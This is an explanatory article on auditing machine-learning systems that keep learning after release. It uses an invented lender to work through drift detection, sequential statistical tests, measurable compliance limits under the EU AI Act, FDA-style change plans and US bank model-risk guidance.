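# Self-auditing machine-learning systems that keep learning online: detecting drift from business goals and compliance rules

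## How a deployed model keeps learning, and what checking it involves

Engineers train most machine-learning models on past data and fix their parameters before release. Other systems keep changing while people use them. They retrain on fresh data, adjust to user feedback, or rewrite the prompts and rules that steer them. They are updated because a model fitted to last year's data slowly loses accuracy as conditions change. But an update can also make predictions worse, shift errors onto one group of people, or improve a metric that no longer measures what the owner wanted.

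Somebody has to check for that, but people can't do all the checking by hand when a system updates every week or every hour. Much of it is automatic, and some is built into the learning system. A *self-audit* is a check of a system's updates in which the system itself supplies some or all of the tests, the data or the verdicts. How well it works depends partly on statistics that predate machine learning by decades, and partly on organisational matters such as who keeps the test cases.

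### Four ways a released model changes

The most direct way to keep a deployed model learning is to update it after each example. The model makes a prediction, receives the true answer and adjusts its parameters before the next case arrives. It adapts quickly but risks *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of older skills when training on new data overwrites the parameters that held them. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a course chapter on AI systems that process personal data, describes a common compromise: a full retrain every month or year, with small incremental updates in between if something urgent comes up.

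Forgetting is a practical problem in factories. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, studied predictive maintenance at the engineering company Bosch, using data from a high-volume precision-machining process. Manufacturers often cannot store the historical data needed for a proper retrain because of its volume, governance rules or system limits. The team's method, ReCL, reconstructs old training data from the trained network itself. This is possible because gradient-based training drives such networks towards solutions that separate the classes by the widest margin, and one can work backwards from such a solution to the data. ReCL mixes the reconstructions with current data at each update, and the team reports large gains both on public datasets and at Bosch. However, where the old data are gone, an auditor cannot use them to test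 for forgetting, and the reconstructions are a poor substitute because they can contain only what the model still retains.

Many teams retrain on a schedule or whenever a drift statistic crosses a fixed threshold. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) describes both rules as simple but brittle, and reports that a learned policy, which weighs signs of drift against the cost of acting, beats a fixed schedule with the same rate of updates. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) deliberately uses a schedule, because performance in its setup kept improving up to very frequent retraining, which left almost nothing for a cleverer trigger to gain, and because planned updates do not disrupt production. The cost of retraining probably explains much of the disagreement. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian,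 Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) compared seven response policies on 13 data streams. Policies that retrain often did best when the cost of retraining was low. At higher costs, a more selective policy overtook them on four streams, each within a limited range of costs.

Customer-facing systems can learn from how customers react. In *reinforcement learning*, the system treats a signal such as a click or a complaint as a reward and shifts towards behaviour that produced more of it. User signals are noisy, so they are usually filtered before they enter the training data. The small language model in *Learning through Discernment* (2026) learns from its daily work without labels, and a judge decides what enters the training stream. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service model for a multilingual food-delivery business. A failure there becomes a training task only after a review of the evidence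 has traced it to the model; faults in other components are sent for repair. The model then acts as its own teacher, using information about the failure instead of a bare reward. Over five rounds, the rate of bad cases found on inspection fell below the previous model's, and user satisfaction caught up with the previous model's.

An agent can also learn by rewriting its own prompts, code or rules instead of updating its parameters. The forecasting system in *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026) follows written guidance that it revises as outcomes come in. Guidance developed on 2024 data kept its gains on commodities and currencies in 2025–26 but failed on search-trend data when the pattern changed. Revising the guidance fixed the search-trend forecasts but made the others slightly worse, so it worked best to use the revised version only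 for search trends. One advantage of text over parameters is that a reader can see what the system has forgotten by checking which rules it deleted.

### A lender and its update loop

The examples from here on use an invented lender whose model predicts which applicants will default. The lender receives 2,000 applications a week, 200 of them from a smaller demographic group, and approves half of all applications. The model updates every week. The version in use is the *incumbent*, and the updated version proposed to replace it is the *candidate*.

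The loop starts with a log in which the lender records each application's inputs, score, decision and exact model version, then adds the outcome when it arrives. The recorded version can easily be wrong. During tests of the security tool in *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026), an automatic file migration changed the model's weights mid-run. The developers concluded that the log must record the model's provenance with every response.

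Outcomes are a harder problem because a default takes months to show, and an applicant whom the lender turned down cannot default. Sadeghian and colleagues track *label availability*, the share of cases in a given window whose true outcome has been recorded. For the lender, it is near 0 for last week's applications and can never rise above 0.5 for any week. They also report accuracy only up to the date for which outcomes have arrived, while checking inputs live.

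Next the lender trains a candidate on a recent stretch of the log. If a partner firm has started to send monthly income in the field for annual income, the candidate learns from that error too. The candidate then goes through the *update gate*, the rule that accepts or rejects it before it goes into service. The gate's decision depends heavily on what it compares the candidate with. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updates to driving planners, includes a standard forgetting score that compares a planner's final skill on each group of data with its skill just after learning that group. For one planner, this score showed no detectable change over 12 runs. Yet the final version scored below the originally deployed planner in every closed-loop test, in which the planner's own actions affect what happens next. The forgetting score missed the damage because, on average, it was already present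 when the planner had just learned each group, which is where the score's comparison starts.

An accepted candidate rarely takes all the traffic at once. In *shadow mode*, it scores every case while the incumbent still makes the decisions. *Online Prediction System for Proactive Autoscaling* (2026) describes a system for forecasting server demand whose new model ran in shadow mode beside the old one, with the two compared daily. Shadow mode is less informative for the lender, because if only the candidate would have approved a loan, nobody learns how the applicant would have repaid it. In a *canary*, the candidate decides a small share of live cases, and it has to stay unchanged while it does so. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating any version produced by further learning during the canary as a new candidate, unless a separately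 justified protocol covers it.

After full release, monitoring takes over, and it too receives uneven attention. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, finds that published work concentrates on the layer that produces predictions and gives the least attention to serving infrastructure, where the security tool's weights changed unnoticed. A fault in a system that never stops learning can also look like normal operation. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a heating and ventilation controller designed with this risk in mind, since a learner that silently starts again from scratch "serves noise while appearing healthy". The controller's software will not start if the stored model does not match the expected architecture.

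When monitoring or the canary turns up a fault, the lender rolls back to the earlier version. Sadeghian and colleagues' design then blocks retraining for a time. An emergency can lift the block if the candidate model was just poor, but if the data were corrupted, the block stays until the data recover or a time limit expires. A rollback restores the model but doesn't undo earlier decisions. Loans that the bad version granted stay on the books, and the people it refused may have gone elsewhere.

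The same team expected its policy, with staged release and rollback, to match or beat every simpler one, but it did not. When a retrain was counted as equal to one prediction error, removing the canary, and rollback with it, raised net utility on 11 of the 13 streams. Net utility here is the number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks, with every error weighted alike. It leaves out other losses, such as those a lender may face if one bad week puts it in breach of discrimination law, so the finding is a reason to measure the drawbacks of a canary but not enough reason to drop it.

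### Three kinds of drift

*Data drift* is a change in the distribution of the inputs a model receives. The lender advertises at universities, and the share of applicants under 25 doubles. A 23-year-old with a given income and credit history is as likely to repay as before, but the lender sees more applicants that age. In symbols, P(X), the distribution of the inputs X, has changed, while P(Y | X), the probability of outcome Y given those inputs, has not.

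*Concept drift* is a change in P(Y | X). For example, after a large employer in the region closes, applicants whose files look just like last year's default more often.

*Objective drift* is a growing gap between what the system optimizes and what its owner or the law requires. The lender trains the model on missed payments in the first three months because waiting for the end of the loan would take years. Early missed payments are a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that is slow, costly or hard to measure. After many updates, the model has become very good at finding borrowers who pay for three months and then stop.

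No single kind of evidence covers all three. The lender can spot the rush of students on the same day from application forms alone. For the closed factory, the forms look the same as before, so the lender needs loan outcomes, which come late and only for approved loans. Both checks can miss the three-month problem, because inputs look normal and the measured error may even be falling as the model predicts its proxy better every month. To catch it, the lender needs evidence from outside the training target, such as full repayment histories, case reviews, or limits derived from its legal duties.

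Some authors call any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes concept drift. Sadeghian and colleagues also set apart data corruption, such as the income field above. An error-rate monitor may not distinguish corruption from concept drift, even though the lender should adapt to a changed economy but not to a broken data feed. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that alarms should depend on whether a change is harmful or benign. In one of their simulated examples, the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%, but a model that separated the two classes well before the change still does so afterwards.

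### False alarms, delays and repeated looks

For any kind of drift, the lender has to decide whether this week's number differs by more than chance would explain. A *hypothesis test* starts from the assumption that nothing has changed, the *null hypothesis*, and calculates the probability that chance alone would produce data at least as unusual as those observed. A test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when that probability is below 5%. The level sets the *false alarm rate*, the probability that a monitor reports a change when there is none. When a change is real, the *detection delay* is the time or number of observations between the change and the alarm.

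Suppose 10% of approved borrowers have always defaulted. If the lender approves 1,000 loans a week, chance typically moves a weekly batch's default rate by 0.95 percentage points (the standard error, √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000)). A two-sided test at the 5% level sets off an alarm when the rate is above 11.9% or below 8.1% (1.96 standard errors from 10%). If the true rate rises to 12%, a weekly batch sets off the alarm about 55% of the time, and the average wait is just under two weeks. The smaller group yields 100 loans a week if the lender approves it at the same rate as everyone else. Its upper limit is 15.9%, so the same rise to 12% sets off the alarm in about one weekly batch in seven, and the average wait is about seven weeks. These waits are in addition to the months a default takes to show.

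A designer can reduce false alarms by accepting a longer delay before the alarm. The monitor in *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) recommends retraining only when three separate detectors agree. After a software update changed the behaviour of a parking service, the alarm came about 10 minutes later, a delay its designers accepted for the sake of precision.

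The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test, but monitoring repeats the test. If the lender tests a fresh batch every week, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, after five weeks and 93% after a year. The chance rises more slowly if the lender pools all loans since the release and reruns the test as they accumulate, because each test shares data with the one before. Five equally spaced tests at the 5% level then give about a 14% chance of a false alarm, ten tests about 19%, and twenty about 25%. The chance keeps rising with more tests, and a lender that never stopped testing would eventually find a "significant" change in a process that had not changed.

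Podkopaev and Ramdas showed the effect by simulation. They drew sequences of up to 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes with a true rate of 60% and computed an ordinary lower confidence bound, designed to fail 10% of the time. When they checked the bound once, at a sample size fixed in advance, its failure rate stayed within 10%. When they checked it repeatedly as data came in, the share of runs in which it had failed at least once soon exceeded 10%. Dividing the permitted error among the checks restores the guarantee, but this correction ignores the overlap between checks and so wastes data. In the same simulations, the corrected bounds were looser at every sample size than bounds derived from betting.

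### Evidence as a bet

An imaginary bettor suspects that the lender's default rate has risen and bets against a house that puts it at 10%. The bettor starts with a capital of 1 and stakes all of it on each loan before the outcome is known. If the bettor's guess is 12%, each default multiplies the capital by 0.12/0.10 = 1.2, and each repaid loan multiplies it by 0.88/0.90 ≈ 0.978. If the house is right, the game is fair because 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.90 × 0.978 = 1, so the capital stays the same on average. The capital is an *e-value*, a measure of evidence against a hypothesis whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. After 1,000 loans, the capital is 8.2 if 120 borrowers defaulted and 0.14 if 100 did.

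If the hypothesis is true, the capital *ever* reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. This is a case of *Ville's inequality*, and the argument is short. Let the bettor stop at the first moment the capital reaches 20. No stopping rule turns a fair game into a profitable one, so the expected capital is still at most 1. If more than 5% of all possible histories reached 20, those histories alone would contribute more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the expectation, which is impossible. The same reasoning gives, for any level α,

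P(capital ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

The bound covers the whole future, so the lender can check the capital after every loan and stop at any time, with at most a 5% overall risk of a false alarm.

If the true rate is 12%, the capital typically reaches 20 after about 1,400 loans, or a week and a half of approvals. A poor guess slows the test but does not weaken the guarantee. If the true rate is 20%, a bettor who guessed 12% needs about 160 loans, while one who guessed 20% would need fewer than 70.

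Long quiet periods delay detection more. If the bettor's capital has sunk to 0.14 over 1,000 ordinary loans and the rate then jumps to 12%, it takes about 2,400 more loans for the capital to reach 20. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a way to avoid this delay, which is to start a new test at every time step and raise the alarm as soon as any test rejects. If each test has a 5% level, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/0.05 = 20 steps. For a lender that starts a new test every week and checks all the tests weekly, that means an average of at least 20 weeks. This guarantee is weaker than a 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but a monitor meant to run for years has to use some guarantee of this kind.

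The same game also gives a range for the default rate. The bettor now plays against every possible rate m, from 0 to 100%, and at each moment rules out every m against which the capital is 20 or more. The capital against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so with probability at least 95% the true rate is never ruled out. The sets of remaining rates form a *confidence sequence*, a series of confidence intervals that stays valid however often one checks it and whenever one stops.

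No bettor needs a good guess in advance, because each can spread the starting capital evenly over all alternative rates. With that strategy, the lender's 120 defaults in 1,000 loans give an interval from 8.6% to 16.1%. This is wider than an ordinary 95% interval, which runs from 10.0% to 14.0%, because it has to stay valid however often the lender checks it. If defaults continue at 12%, the interval excludes the old rate of 10% after about 3,500 loans and narrows to between 10.8% and 13.3% after 10,000.

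Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to warn when a deployed model's error has risen too far. Before release, they compute an upper bound on the model's error from a labelled sample. As live outcomes arrive, they update a lower bound on its current error, and they raise a warning once this lower bound exceeds the original upper bound by more than a tolerance fixed in advance. The method requires a bounded measure of error, which rules out some common ones, and it requires true outcomes, though these can arrive late. Betting bounds of the kind they use also assume that the average error on live data is constant. When that average drifts, they use a different confidence sequence that bounds its running average.

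### Degrees of self-audit

The lender still has to decide who does the checking. Choosing the metric, holding the test data and giving the verdict can each be done inside or outside the learning system.

| Arrangement at the lender | Who chooses the metric | Who holds the test data | Who gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk staff test every candidate themselves | Risk staff | Risk staff, out of the system's reach | Risk staff |
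| The system applies a fixed rule to results on hidden cases | Risk staff | Risk staff, out of the system's reach | The system, by the fixed rule |
| The system picks test cases from its own log | Risk staff | The system | The system, by the fixed rule |
| The system runs the whole check | The system | The system | The system |

The top row is a *sealed audit*, a check whose test cases and scores the learning system can neither see nor change. Real systems combine the tasks differently. The loop in *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* runs automatically up to the gate, and a human must approve any model before it reaches users. Under the protocol in *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution*, new guidance goes into use if it outperforms the old on held-back data, so a fixed comparison determines the verdict. In the bottom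 row, the verdict may rest only on the system's opinion of its own work, and experiments are needed to determine how reliable that opinion is.

Control of the test data deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. The 5% guarantee assumes that the bettor places each bet before seeing the outcome and that nobody drops inconvenient cases. At the lender, the incumbent model selects the cases, because it decides who receives a loan and the lender only observes outcomes for loans it makes. If a candidate model is tested on those outcomes, the test leaves out applicants whom earlier versions refused, even if risk staff lock the file away. The lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants whom the model would turn down, and keep their outcomes out of the training data. It would pay for some extra defaults, but it would get test cases that no version of the model had selected.

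## Turning business goals and legal rules into measurable limits

Besides sound test cases, an audit needs a written standard for failure. "Treat applicants fairly" is too vague to check automatically, and even a numerical limit can be ambiguous. Suppose the lender's policy is to keep the approval rates of the smaller group and of everyone else within 5 percentage points of each other. Two analysts could reach opposite verdicts on the same model if one measures the difference over a week and the other over a year, or if only one counts applications that people abandoned halfway.

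### The six parts of a limit

A limit that a program can check has six parts. The *metric* is the quantity to calculate, and the *population* is the set of cases that count. The *reference* is the figure or model to compare the result with, and the *tolerance* is how far the result may fall short of it. The *time window* is the period the calculation covers, and the *action on breach* is what happens if the limit is broken.

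The table below sets out three limits for the lender. For the profit figures, assume that a repaid loan earns €300, a default loses €2,000, and every default shows within 12 months. At the usual default rate of 10%, the average loan earns 0.9 × 300 − 0.1 × 2,000 = €70.

| Part | Profit | Accuracy | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Average profit per loan | Chance that the model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid | Approval rate of all other applicants minus that of the smaller group |
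| Population | All loans granted | Loans with a known outcome, kept out of training | All completed applications |
| Reference | €70, the average before release | The first released version, run on the same loans | Zero |
| Tolerance | €15 | 0.01 | 5 percentage points |
| Time window | One quarter's loans, counted 12 months after the quarter ends | The latest 12 months of outcomes, at every update | The latest four weeks, checked weekly |
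| Action on breach | Stop automatic updates and review the lending policy | Reject the candidate and keep the incumbent | Restore the last version that met the limit, and have staff review refusals |

The time window has to cover enough data to keep false alarms rare. The average profit on one week's 1,000 loans has a standard error of about €22, so a weekly check with a €15 tolerance would raise a false alarm about one week in four. Over a quarter's 13,000 loans, the standard error falls to €6, and fewer than 1% of checks raise a false alarm. The approval gap has a similar problem because the smaller group sends only 200 applications a week. Even if both groups have the same true approval rate, the measured gap exceeds 5 points in about 9% of single weeks, but in fewer than 1% of four-week windows.

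The response to a breached limit must also suit the period over which the limit is measured. The lender can see an approval gap as soon as it makes the decisions, so restoring an earlier version of the model can stop the harm. By the time the lender can count the profit on a quarter's loans, the model has gone through at least 52 more updates. Going back one version would achieve nothing, so breaching the profit limit leads to a policy review.

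For accuracy, the important choice is which model to compare each candidate with. Suppose the first version scores 0.75 and the lender compares each candidate only with the incumbent. After 25 updates that each lose the permitted 0.01, the model would score 0.5, which is no better than guessing on this metric, without ever breaching the limit. Comparing candidates with a *frozen reference model*, an old version kept running unchanged, prevents this. Because both models score the same loans, a recession that makes all borrowers harder to predict does not by itself count against the candidate.

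Statistics can show whether a tolerance is large enough to detect, but not how large it should be. A drop of €15 is about a fifth of the lender's profit per loan, and someone with authority over the business has to decide whether that loss is acceptable. Setting the tolerance for the approval gap at 5 points is also a legal and moral judgement.

### What the EU AI Act requires of a system that keeps learning

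The lender can choose its profit limit freely, but it must base its accuracy and fairness limits on the law, which contains few numbers. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems, which include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. These duties were to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses. Credit assessment is on that list, as the National Law Review notes. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

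The Omnibus did not change the passages on continual learning. Some of them, including Article 43 on assessments and Article 72 on monitoring, are outside the postponed sections. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define "high-risk" are postponed, so in practice these articles can hardly take effect before those rules do.

A system that enters service before its compliance date has a grace period, which ends when the provider (here the lender, which built the model) makes a significant change to the design. Weekly updates that refit the same kind of model to newer data arguably leave the design unchanged, but the Omnibus does not settle the point.

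Once the duties apply, the lender must carry out a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(2), providers of credit-scoring systems do this themselves. They must repeat it after a *substantial modification*, which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

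Under Article 43(4) of the Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to a learning system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Under *Recital 128*, in the Act's preamble, the provider must also have assessed the changes at that point. Without this exception, a system that learns every week might need a new assessment each time.

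The exception gives the lender a reason to write precise limits early. An inspector can check a commitment like "the model will refit weekly on the same input fields, and its approval gap will stay below 5 points", but not "the model will learn from new data", which describes nearly every possible update. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to draw the initial assessment. A broader assessment saves them later work but gives less information about the system that will be running a year later.

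Even routine retraining can be a borderline case. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company regularly retrains a hiring model on the latest 12 months of applications, which may inadvertently change how well it performs for different demographic groups. In another, staff use the vendor's settings to change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. This changes who is shortlisted without changing the code or training data. The lender could similarly change who is approved by moving its cut-off, and an audit that starts only when a new model version appears would miss the change. Schnurr suggests that regulators publish criteria for such cases, with numerical thresholds where feasible.

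Article 15(4) covers *feedback loops*, in which a system's outputs shape its later inputs. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs feed into future operations, and must take measures against any loops that remain. The lender has such a loop because it has no repayment records for the people it refused, so later versions of its system cannot learn that a refusal was mistaken. The random sample of refused applicants suggested earlier would be one measure against this, if the lender trains on some of their outcomes.

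Article 72 requires *post-market monitoring*, in which the provider collects and analyses performance data throughout the system's life to check that it still complies. The technical documentation includes a written plan for this monitoring. The Omnibus replaced the Commission's power to impose a uniform template by law with a duty to publish guidance, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the credit rules apply. Until then, providers have to design their own plans, and limits in six parts are a reasonable core for one.

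### What the audit log has to contain

Monitoring depends on records. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The records must help identify situations in which a system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and support post-market monitoring.

The lender can recalculate the three limits from its log of applications, but it can't reconstruct why a particular update went into service unless the log also has an entry for every candidate update, including the rejected ones. Each entry would identify the training data, the results at the update gate, the exact limits and approval cut-off in force that day, and anyone who overrode the result. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* explains that when retraining is automatic, a team must be able to trace what changed in the model and how the automated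 tests went before it can decide whether to revert.

A log that the audited system or its developers can edit is weak evidence. A common safeguard uses a *hash*, a short code calculated from a piece of data that changes if the data changes. Each log entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so editing an old entry creates a mismatch with the next one. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate every hash. The lender can make this detectable by sending the latest hash to an outside party each week, because a rewritten log would not match the outside party's copies. These hashes cannot show whether an entry was true when the system wrote it.

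The Act sets a general minimum of six months for keeping the log, but the profit limit covers loans from a whole quarter and counts them 12 months after it ends, so the lender needs some records for at least 15 months. Data protection law, however, bars organisations from keeping personal data for longer than they need them. Writing the limits first also helps the lender decide how long to keep records, because a stated time window gives a reason for keeping a record and a date for deleting it.

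### A change plan in the style of the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for approving changes to medical devices in advance. Its current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A device maker submits a plan with the device, and once the FDA has authorised both, the maker can make the planned changes without a new application for each, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* explains that the plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and releasing them, and their likely impact.

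The FDA does not regulate lenders, but the format suits any system that learns. The lender could include such a plan in its technical documentation under the AI Act. Here is an example of one it might write.

| Permitted change | Test before release | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly refit on the latest 12 months of outcomes, with the same input fields | Accuracy limit on the held-back loans; approval-gap limit on the last four weeks of applications, scored again with the candidate | Reject the candidate and keep the incumbent; after three failures in a row, stop automatic updates |
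| New cut-off score, as long as between 45% and 55% of applicants would be approved | Approval gap and expected profit, recalculated on the last quarter's applications | Keep the old cut-off |
| Replacement of an input field that a supplier withdraws | Old and new fields side by side for four weeks; predicted default risk must agree within 2 percentage points for 99% of applicants | Keep the new field out of the model and pass affected applications to staff |

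Suppose in week 30 a candidate scores 0.744 for accuracy and the first version scores 0.750 on the same loans. The loss is within the tolerance of 0.01. But when the lender rescores the last four weeks of applications with the candidate, the approval gap is 5.6 points, so the gate rejects it. The lender logs both results and keeps the incumbent. It is not allowed to raise the gap tolerance to 6 points to let the candidate through, because that would change the plan that the original assessment covered.

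The impact assessment should also cover combinations of changes. Suppose the approval gap is 1 point, and a refit and a new cut-off would each raise it to 3.5 if released alone, so both pass. If their effects add up, releasing them in the same week raises the gap to 6 points, which breaches the limit. The lender therefore has to test the exact combination it is about to release.

Changes outside the table need a new assessment if they affect compliance or the system's purpose. Adding applicants' bank transactions as an input may well affect compliance, and using the model for business loans would change its purpose. Schnurr notes that under the EU's general guide to product rules, a manufacturer reassessing a modified product does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not affect.

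The FDA reviews a device maker's plan before the product reaches patients, while under the EU exception the lender writes its own plan and carries out its own assessment, and an authority may look at it only later. Both systems also need evidence that an update stayed within its plan. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) propose a statistical certificate to provide it.

### Guidance for American banks

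The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued SR 11-7 in 2011, and it was the main guidance on models in American banking for 15 years. On 17 April 2026, the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models.

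The new guidance covers statistical models and conventional machine learning, such as a default-prediction model, but not generative AI or AI agents. The regulators plan to ask banks for information about their use of AI, including these newer kinds. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned. An agent that rewrites its own lending rules would for now fall outside the guidance, although the regulators expect the bank to decide how to control it through its own risk management.

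SR 26-2 describes three practices that matter for a model that keeps changing. *Outcomes analysis* compares predictions with what happened and looks for persistent deviations beyond the bank's own performance thresholds. *Ongoing monitoring* checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. *Effective challenge* is critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and influential enough to get changes made. A model's automatic assessment of its own update could inform these experts but not replace them.

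The guidance sets no thresholds. How often a bank validates a model depends partly on how often and how extensively the model changes, and validation generally comes before first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, sound practice is to restrict the model's use or watch it more closely. The guidance does not discuss weekly updates, but on one reading the lender could fit them into this scheme by having experts validate the change plan and the update gate, then using the gate to check each candidate.

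SR 26-2 also has limited force. The regulators consider it most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. At $10,000 a loan, the lender would make only $2.6 billion in loans over five years. The guidance may still cover a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models, such as one that leaves most of its credit decisions to a model. But SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may act only if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

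### Continuous auditing-based conformity assessment

An auditor who visits the lender every six months finds a model that has changed 26 times since the last visit. In *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, researchers at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German institute, propose closing such gaps with a method of the same name (CABCA). Under CABCA, a company first sets up the monitoring, and automated assessment then runs for as long as the system does.

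Setup starts with the company defining a quality requirement for each risk. For each requirement, it measures *artifacts*, which are things a machine-learning pipeline uses or produces, such as datasets, model parameters, test results, indicators of robustness, and measures of how much each input matters. At the lender, one risk is that the model refuses creditworthy people from the smaller group more often than others. The requirement could be the approval-gap limit, and the artifacts would be the decision log and the results of scoring past applications with each candidate model.

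New evidence triggers each reassessment, rather than a fixed schedule. Each weekly candidate brings a new dataset, new parameters and new test results, which software collects and converts into a standard format. External auditors assess this evidence against the requirements and report to an authority, which decides whether to issue or revoke the certificate. External assessment would be voluntary for the lender, since the AI Act allows providers of credit-scoring systems to assess themselves.

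Under this arrangement, the auditors decide whether the lender complies, but their evidence still comes from the lender's own pipeline. If the pipeline leaves out some refused applications, the auditors will calculate correctly from incomplete data. They could reduce this risk by running every candidate on test cases they keep themselves, as in a sealed audit. Continuous assessment still cannot make up for a badly chosen requirement, and an automatic system can keep confirming each week, for years, that such a requirement is met.

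### What the limits leave out

Some duties have no natural threshold. Article 15(4) requires effort "as far as possible", and what is possible depends on cost and the state of the art. The lender can turn part of this duty into a limit, such as at least 20 loans a week to randomly chosen applicants whom the model would refuse, though whether 20 is enough is debatable. Checking for documents can avoid the vague wording. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* lists yes-or-no checks, including whether the system's accuracy, error rates and limits are on record, but a lender could truthfully answer yes even if its model were terrible.

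Limits can also conflict. If a quarter of those 20 applicants default, the loans lose €275 each on average, or €5,500 a week. The average profit across all loans falls from €70 to about €63. That uses up almost half the profit limit's tolerance even though nothing has gone wrong. The lender can exclude these loans from the profit limit or widen the tolerance, but it should choose before the first breach, while nobody has a stake in the choice.

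Privacy rules create a harder conflict, because measuring an approval gap between ethnic groups requires data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU law treats as specially protected. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added to the AI Act, lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if no other data will do. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. With weekly monitoring, correction is never quite finished, and deleting the data removes the evidence that would show an old bias returning. The article also bars other parties from accessing the data, so on its plain wording an outside auditor could not recalculate the approval gap from individual records and would have to rely on the lender's totals.

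A system can meet a limit without serving the law's purpose. Suppose the lender approves 80 of the smaller group's 200 weekly applicants (40%) and 920 of the other 1,800 (51%). The 11-point gap is a clear breach. The lender then adds an online tool that estimates people's chances before they apply, and 60 members of the smaller group see low scores and decide not to apply. The same 80 people get loans, but out of 140 applicants, so the group's approval rate rises to 57% and the breach disappears. Nobody has gained a loan, and 60 people no longer receive a decision they could challenge. Counting everyone who uses the tool as an applicant would expose this particular workaround. Later sections cover how to choose between fairness metrics and how to detect proxies that have stopped tracking their goals.

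Harm can also arise when systems that each meet their own limits interact. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The rating system's supplier recalibrates its model on newer data, within its declared plan, and accuracy improves for elderly patients. But the alarm system was validated on the old ratings, so its performance may get worse even though it hasn't changed. The lender faces the same risk if it buys a credit score from another company, so its own change plan should treat an update to that score as a change to its model, and test for it.

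## Testing whether the incoming data have changed

A lender can detect data drift from application forms months before the loan outcomes arrive, but it cannot detect pure concept drift from them. The lender can check for data drift with a *two-sample test*, which compares two sets of cases, such as last year's applications and this week's. The test calculates the *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets came from the same distribution.

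### Testing one feature at a time

The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test* suits a numerical feature such as income. For each amount z, take the share of applicants in each set who earn z or less, F_old(z) and F_new(z). The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

If the lender compares 2,000 applications with a much larger reference, a gap above 3.0 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. The test is least sensitive at the extremes of the range, where both shares are close to 0 or 1. It also requires values with a natural order. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of how a customer applied: in a branch, online, by phone or after a marketing call. These values have no such order, so the largest gap would depend on how the analyst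 listed them.

The *chi-square test* compares counts in categories, in any order. O is the observed count in a category and E the count that the reference would lead one to expect:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

If nothing has changed, X² averages about the number of categories minus one, its *degrees of freedom*. Analysts also apply the test to numbers by sorting them into bands, but this discards information. Suppose 50% of applicants have low incomes, 30% middle and 20% high, and the partner firm that sends monthly income in the annual field supplies 5% of applications. The error changes these shares only to 52.5%, 28.5% and 19%. On 2,000 applications, X² is about 5.0, below the 5% critical value of 5.99, so the test misses the error. The KS test on raw incomes catches it easily, because nearly 5% of applicants now seem to earn under €10,000 a year, compared with almost none in the reference data.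 Du Pisanie and colleagues advise testing both the banded and the raw values.

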